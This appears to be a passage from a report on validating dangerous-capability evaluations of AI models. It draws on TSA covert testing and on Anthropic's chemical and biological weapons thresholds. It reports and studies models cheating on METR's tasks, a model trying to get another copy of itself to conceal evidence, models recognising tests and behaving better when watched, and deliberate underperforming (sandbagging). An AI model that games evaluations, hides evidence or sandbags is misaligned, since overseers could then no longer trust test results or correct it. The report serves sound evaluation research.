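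Airport screeners did much worse in undercover tests. In *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, Roth (2016), the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that his office had carried out eight covert audits since 2004, and called the latest results troubling. The official figures are secret. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that the TSA had failed to stop inspectors carrying weapons or explosives 95 per cent of the time. *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* (Security Sales & Integration) cites a source who put the 2017 failure rate at around 80 per cent.

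Those figures are alarming if they are right, but surprise probably explains only part of them. The annual review tests separate skills, while the inspectors tested the whole checkpoint. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) found weaknesses in the equipment as well as in the screeners' performance. A scanner that can't detect an explosive will miss it even in an announced test. To isolate the effect of surprise, inspectors would have to take the same items through the same checkpoints with and without warning.

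The TSA came closer to that comparison by accident. In its own covert programme, local role players carry knives, guns or fake bombs through the checkpoint. Some airports had suspiciously high detection rates, so the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports in fiscal year 2015. Grover reports that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than against the local ones. TSA officials said the first results seemed to confirm their fear that the local tests had not stayed secret.

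This is better evidence that warning test-takers raises scores, because both sets of testers used the same kind of test. It isn't conclusive, since the local results came from earlier tests and the TSA was still investigating the cause. The gap narrowed after the TSA briefed airport security directors on the findings, which suggests that some of it came from how local staff ran the tests.

The TSA also tests screeners during ordinary work by projecting fictional weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags. Because a computer inserts the false images, it can score each screener many times without a role player whom somebody might recognise. But this tests only how well screeners read X-ray images, and in fiscal year 2013 nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no results.

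### A score that depends on how cheating counts

An AI model can exploit a test's scoring without being told that it is taking a test, because the scoring program is often part of the environment it works in. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

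The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, with the attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none published |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

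A smaller invented example shows why no rule for scoring cheating is obviously right. Out of ten tasks, a model solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the evaluator drops those four tasks. Without cheating, the model might have solved none of the four or all of them, so its honest rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Dropping the four tasks assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve honestly. That seems unlikely, since a model gains most from cheating on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make even the lowest estimate too high.

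The choice of how to score cheating also affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The right scoring rule depends partly on the mission. Extracting a hidden answer is no evidence that a model can do the research the task called for. But when the test is for a cyber attack threshold, finding a way around restrictions may be part of the dangerous ability.

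METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon test contributed little to it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Models that recognise a test

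Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). In an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

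Such a count misses any model that recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Researchers can instead show a model records of tests and of ordinary use and ask it to tell them apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, also from 2025, used this method on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted.

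By 2026, some evaluators could not reach a conclusion because models were aware of being tested. According to Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found high levels of this awareness in the model's reasoning and gave no formal assessment, because it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. In June, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

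Recognising a test matters because it changes how models behave, as Apollo and OpenAI found. Training had reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But when the researchers varied how much awareness of being tested appeared in the models' reasoning, they found that the more aware the models were, the fewer covert actions they took. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement was due to models recognising the tests.

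The more tests the model recognises, the more this distorts the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 8.1 per cent of cases, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will observe misbehaviour in 1.9 per cent of cases.

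METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. That is reasonable, but it means that a clean result can be taken as evidence either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and evaluators need evidence from outside the test to tell which.

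### Failing without being unable

Most of this evidence concerns how a model tends to behave. Concluding that a model cannot do a task because it failed a test also requires good elicitation and requires the model to make a full attempt. Weak elicitation is probably the more common problem, and evaluators can reduce it by spending more money and time.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra time and better tools don't help if the model doesn't use them. Apollo's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024) tested models on multiplication problems. In one condition, documents that the models read during the task implied that a high score would lead developers to remove the models' arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 per cent of the problems correctly when a high score had good consequences and 34 per cent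 when it had bad ones.

That model is now old, and the researchers had shown it the incentive. The experiment therefore shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but not how often current models do so in ordinary capability tests. It still undermines the assumption that a low score always reflects low ability, particularly when a model can infer that a high score would lead to restrictions.

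### Planting an ability to see whether testers find it

Evaluators can't check their elicitation against a model's true ability if nobody knows what that ability is. Researchers can get around this by taking a model with a known ability, training it to conceal that ability in ordinary use, and seeing how much of it testers can recover. The TSA similarly tests screeners by projecting a fictional gun onto an X-ray image.

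In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. When the testers had no good examples and could only train the model using grades of its answers, training still often worked, but less reliably.

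In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Changing the prompts did not reliably recover the hidden ability. Training on a single correct example consistently recovered it, but also raised the scores of some models that had hidden nothing.

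Those extra gains are false alarms when the goal is to catch a deceptive model, but they are more useful for deciding whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. If training on one example raises an honest model's score, the original score probably understated what a determined user could get from the model. The training may also have taught the model something new, although one example is unlikely to teach much.

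Both studies support training a model on the task before concluding that the model can't do it. But researchers had trained these models to conceal an ability, and if a model came to do so by itself, the ability might be harder to recover. The method also needs a correct example, which may not exist for a task that no human can do, and which testers may not want to create for a task such as making a pathogen. An evaluation team that fails to recover a planted ability has good reason to distrust its own negative results, but success shows only that the team can recover an ability hidden in that way.

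### Realism, surprise and their costs

More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Evaluators can replace invented companies and implausible emergencies with working software, ordinary files and tasks with no obvious testing purpose. This takes a lot of work, and the most dangerous requests may look like tests however carefully evaluators write them. Realistic tests can also cause harm, as AISI found when agents with open internet access acted against real people.

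Surprise tests have worked well in airports, but they need testers whom nobody recognises. They can also damage trust. Lit told NPR that her study was "a real career-ender", because handlers felt deceived and would not cooperate with further research. Evaluators can't lose an AI model's cooperation in this way, but they have to keep writing new tests because published ones may end up in later models' training data. Keeping tests secret helps prevent this but makes the results harder for outsiders to check, as with the classified airport figures.

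Developers can also test a new model by replaying records of real conversations or coding sessions, stopping each at a chosen point and letting the model continue. This makes the setting realistic and lets the developer compare several models from the same starting point. Users' privacy limits who may run such a test. If the model uses tools, the tester has to simulate their replies, which can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Ordinary records also contain few attempts at serious harm, so replay is better for measuring common behaviour than for ruling out a rare and dangerous ability.

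Monitoring a model while it does real work requires no staged test. METR says OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use revealed several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. But such monitoring can begin only once the model is doing real work, and METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

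## Standards and methods for validating a dangerous-capability evaluation

Developers must decide whether to release a model even though every kind of test described so far has gaps. Several organisations have written standards for the tests used in these decisions. Some standards call for evidence that the results hold for the real task, while others call only for careful testing or full reporting.

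### What the written standards ask for

Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish standards for educational and psychological tests. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2014 edition's definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting scores for a proposed use, which is close to Messick's view. The associations recognise several sources of evidence, including the test's content and the relation between its scores and other measures. They require a tester who claims that a score predicts performance to support that prediction, but they don't require a study of later performance for every test.

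The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its standards for model evaluations are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Of these, external validity concerns the mission, because the developer has to justify applying a result outside the test. The Code doesn't require developers to compare scores with performance on a real task, so a reasoned argument may be enough.

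In its voluntary 2023 risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to test a system in conditions similar to its actual use and to document how far the results generalise. This is sensible advice for a customer-service chatbot, but nobody can follow it literally for a dangerous capability, because the relevant conditions are those of an attack. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), NIST's AI centre has more recently cautioned that evaluators should rarely consider AI evaluation solved and should acknowledge the basic limits of measurement.

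*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more detailed standard for the narrower purpose of reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a developer describes the threat model, the questions, the graders and how often they agreed, the active safeguards, the elicitation, and how people did on the same test. The developer also states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, what would falsify its conclusion, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release.

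McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could follow it completely and still report a bad test, although readers would then have a good chance of noticing. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, for example, it turned a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. The change probably made the test more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless OpenAI documents what it changed. When details might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

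| Standard | Main requirement | Evidence about the real task |
|---|---|---|
| American testing standards | Support for each proposed use of a score | Needed if the use depends on a prediction |
| EU Code of Practice | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | A justification for applying results outside the test |
| NIST framework | Tests in conditions like those of actual use | Asked for, but impossible for an attack |
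| STREAM | Full reporting of the test and its interpretation | Not required |

None of the four sets a minimum for how closely scores must track real performance, and agreement on one may not come soon. *Evaluation Cards* reviewed 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices and extracted 730 items from them, but the studies used "evaluation" for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society. It is also unclear how much STREAM has changed what developers report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard, but all three were published before it.

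### State the claim first

Salaudeen and colleagues propose a way to work out which evidence a particular test needs. The evaluator first writes down the claim and decides whether it is about a construct, such as reasoning, or about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion. They use "criterion" more broadly than this report has so far, to include a score on another test as well as performance on a mission. The evaluator then asks how far the claim is from what the test measured.

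They illustrate this with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Claim about the model | Distance from the test | Validity that needs most attention |
|---|---|---|
| It can solve Olympiad problems | None | Content, and external if the setting changes |
| It can answer textbook questions on linear algebra | A different measurable result | Criterion |
| It reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert | An unobservable ability | Construct |

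Content and external validity matter for all three claims. For the textbook claim, the evaluator can check whether models with better Olympiad scores also answer more textbook questions. If they do, the prediction is useful even if nobody knows which ability explains it. The claim about reasoning needs much more support. Scores should agree with other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of memory, and the evaluator has to explain how reasoning relates to both kinds of measure. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI research still lacks an explicit network of such relationships, which Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct needed.

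Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a test. For example, if a developer trains its models to do well on a benchmark that regulators use, the scores can rise without any gain in the ability that regulators care about.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the framework to questions for policymakers about what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. These questions are useful for checking advertising. A company that says its model has "graduate-level reasoning" because it answered multiple-choice science questions can narrow its claim to say that the model answers such questions well.

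Narrowing the published claim works less well for dangerous capabilities. "The model failed most of these 200 questions" is a well-supported claim, but the developer can't tell from it whether release is safe. Somebody still has to infer that the model won't help an attacker, and readers can't examine that inference if it is left out of the published claim.

The claim also has to be precise enough to test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) that AI researchers tend to go from a vague concept to a test without defining the concept. "Help for novices" is one such concept, because trials of AI assistance have counted both biology students and philosophers as novices.

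### Two thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, explains both. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

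The CB-1 conclusion began as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports planning trials, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous help from the model) and several sets of biology questions. Anthropic could not rule out a serious uplift from these results, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. By April 2026 the evidence had become more direct. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave specific information that people could act on and had probably crossed CB-1. None of this required proof that a novice had made anything. Anthropic accepted that a mistake would mean unnecessary safeguards.

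The CB-2 conclusion depends on two comparisons. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, found only modest differences across its tests, and saw no improvement on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It had earlier compared Mythos 5.1 with the threshold itself and judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short. Two of the automated CB-2 tests involved designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would still package DNA. But the judgment relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and found its strategic judgment and original ideas lacking.

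There are doubts about both kinds of test. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons. The model could use only one million tokens on the RNA task, which may have been too few to show its full ability, since models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving at 100 million. Extra tokens may affect performance on biology tasks differently, but Anthropic could check by rerunning the task with a larger budget.

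The inference from these failures to a real weapons programme, which is the extrapolation step in Kane's chain, has the least evidence. A model with poor strategic judgment can't replace an expert who is needed for that judgment. But a well-funded group might already have someone with good judgment and need the model only for knowledge its members lack. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. These judgments can both be true because the threshold requires a model to replace experts, not just help them.

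The exact wording of the threshold therefore matters a great deal, and it has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may have been one, but a model that helps an expert team a lot without replacing anyone seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy's changes since the previous report. This may be the same rewording.

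Evaluators who judge each new model by its resemblance to the last one can also miss a gradual increase in capability. If each of five successive models scores 3 points higher than the one before, the fifth is 15 points better than the model that the experts originally examined. Anthropic limited this problem for Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, which it had tested only weeks earlier. In July, it had used a similar comparison to judge that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asked why Fable needed stricter biology safeguards if Opus 5 did not.

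Outside checks would help validate these evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the model before release. The system card's summary cites external findings to support the conclusion about AI research, but none to support the conclusion about weapons.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 but still released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1. Those safeguards would reduce the damage if the conclusion were wrong.

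### A validation plan for an imagined battery

Suppose a developer wants to use a low score on a battery of 200 questions as evidence that a model can't help novices with a harmful laboratory task. The numbers in this plan are invented.

The developer first states a claim that testing could disprove: "People without laboratory training who have eight weeks, a laboratory and this model are less than 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than similar people who have only the internet." Under a threat model in which 20 people a year try, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting through all the other stages of an attack, a 5-point gain would lead to 0.1 extra attacks a year (20 × 0.05 × 0.10), or one a decade. Whether that is tolerable is a political question. A developer that finds it intolerable needs a stricter claim or strong safeguards, and should say so before testing.

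To check that a battery covers the whole task, two groups of experts first list the ways a novice could do it, working separately and without seeing the battery. The overlap between their lists helps estimate the total number of routes, just as ecologists use overlapping samples to estimate animal populations. Suppose one group lists 10 routes and the other 8, with 6 in common, making 12 different routes. The second group found 60 per cent of the first group's routes. If it also found 60 per cent of all routes, there are about 13, so both groups probably missed at least one. The true number could be higher, because experts with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The developer then checks that the questions cover every route on the lists, including the practical problems that usually stop beginners.

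**Scoring.** Experts who have done similar laboratory work mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the developer compares their marks with one another and with the automatic grader's. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha when scores decide whether a developer may deploy a model. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If half the answers are useful to an attacker, chance disagreement is 50 per cent, so two graders who disagree on 10 per cent of answers have an alpha of 0.80. If only a tenth of the answers are useful, chance disagreement is 18 per cent, and the same rate of disagreement between graders gives an alpha of only 0.44.

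Publishing this figure would improve on common practice. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The developer should also report how many useful answers the automatic grader marked as useless, since this error would make a dangerous model look safe.

The developer next needs a harmless stand-in task that novices can attempt in reality, using safe materials but techniques similar to those of the dangerous task, and with similar difficulty. Experts can judge how similar the two tasks are. Laboratories licensed to handle dangerous organisms could check part of this by comparing their trained staff's success rates on matching steps with safe and dangerous materials. The match will never be exact. A model may be more accurate about common laboratory organisms than about a rare pathogen, especially if its developer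 removed hazardous texts from the training data. The stand-in would then overstate the danger, which is the safer direction for this claim.

One trial shows how much one model helps. To learn what the battery's scores mean, the developer has to run the trial with several models whose scores differ. Suppose 300 people use each of four models and another 300 have only the internet, and 15 (5 per cent) of the internet-only group succeed. The last column gives the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence.

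| Model | Score on the battery | Succeeded at the stand-in | Gain over internet alone | Gain could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 15 of 300 | 0 points | 3 points |
| B | 40% | 18 of 300 | 1 point | 4 points |
| C | 55% | 27 of 300 | 4 points | 7 points |
| D | 70% | 42 of 300 | 9 points | 13 points |

The results support the claim for models A and B only. Model C's estimated gain is below 5 points, but the trial can't rule out a gain above 5. Active Site's trial had 153 participants, and this one would need 1,500. Ruling out a gain of half a point would take 100 times as many, so no laboratory trial will show that a model gives almost no help. Several developers could share the cost, since they all need to know how scores relate to real performance.

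**Elicitation.** A team that has passed a planted-ability check gets the best score it can from the new model with safeguards switched off. A second team then works on the same model for longer. If the second team raises the score by 8 points, the developer should assume that an outsider could gain at least as much.

**The threshold.** Model B scored 40 per cent, the highest score for which the trial supported the claim. The developer subtracts 8 points to allow for better elicitation and another 5 because, on 200 questions, a model can score that far below its true level by chance. The threshold is therefore 27 per cent, and any model above it needs either stronger safeguards or its own trial. The threshold also depends on new models resembling the four in the trial. A model that was much better at interpreting photographs of failed experiments, for example, might help novices more than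 a trial model with the same score.

The conclusion needs an expiry date because people can learn to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. If better tools have been adding 1.5 points a month to the scores of older models, the 8-point margin will last a little over five months at that rate, so the conclusion should expire after five. An expiry date works for a model on the developer's own servers. McCaslin and colleagues note that releasing a model for download is often irreversible. The margin for such a model has to cover all the years in which somebody might use it.

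**What would overturn the conclusion.** The developer publishes a list before it sees the results, and withdraws the conclusion if any of these things happens:

- An outside team gets a score above 40 per cent from the model.
- The developer's own team fails to recover a planted ability.
- A later trial finds a gain of 5 points or more with a model that passed.
- Experts find a practicable route that the battery doesn't cover.

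An absence of reported misuse should not count as confirmation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake with self-driving cars. California collected companies' reports of disengagements during road tests. These reports depend on the routes a company chose and the miles it drove as well as how safe its cars are, so they can't be used on their own to rank companies. To interpret an absence of misuse reports, a model's developer would need to know how many people tried to misuse it and how many of those attempts anyone would have noticed.

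### Whether to act on an unvalidated test

No developer is known to have completed a plan like this, so for now the choice is between acting on unvalidated tests and ignoring them. Those who favour precaution argue that waiting for proof could be disastrous, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn that classifying models by benchmarks that don't capture their risk can create a false sense of security. An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias developers towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and suggests intermediate warning levels.

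False alarms also do harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives, and that they then blocked about 85 per cent fewer requests. They still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently thought that the safeguards had stopped a lot of legitimate work, though the figure doesn't show that 85 per cent of the earlier blocks were mistakes.

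Much of the dispute depends on how these costs compare. Suppose that safeguards are worth having whenever the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost, that threshold is 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test, and that the test performs like the one in the opening table that 40 per cent of able units and 2 per cent of unable units passed. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous falls only to about 3 per cent, which is well above the threshold, so the safeguards should clearly stay. To bring the probability down to 0.1 per cent, the test would have to detect about 98 per cent of dangerous models.

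If the harm is only 20 times as great as the burden safeguards place on biologists, the safeguards are worth having only when the probability of harm is above 5 per cent, and the same weak result is enough to justify removing them. People may therefore disagree about acting on a poor test because they disagree about the size of that burden, even if they agree about the test itself.

When the possible harm is very large, it seems reasonable to let an unvalidated test justify adding safeguards but to require much better evidence before removing them. However, a developer whose tests can only bring new restrictions has a reason to run fewer of them, or to try less hard to elicit dangerous capabilities. Regulators could avoid that by making safeguards the default for any model above some general level of ability, and letting developers relax them if a validated test shows that doing so is safe.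 Developers would then have a reason to pay for validation trials.

By that rule, Anthropic was right to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities without proof that it had them. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 matters more for Mythos 5.1, because vetted users can get that model with some of the biological safeguards relaxed. Anthropic is therefore relying on its vetting of those users as well as its tests, and it needs evidence that the vetting works.
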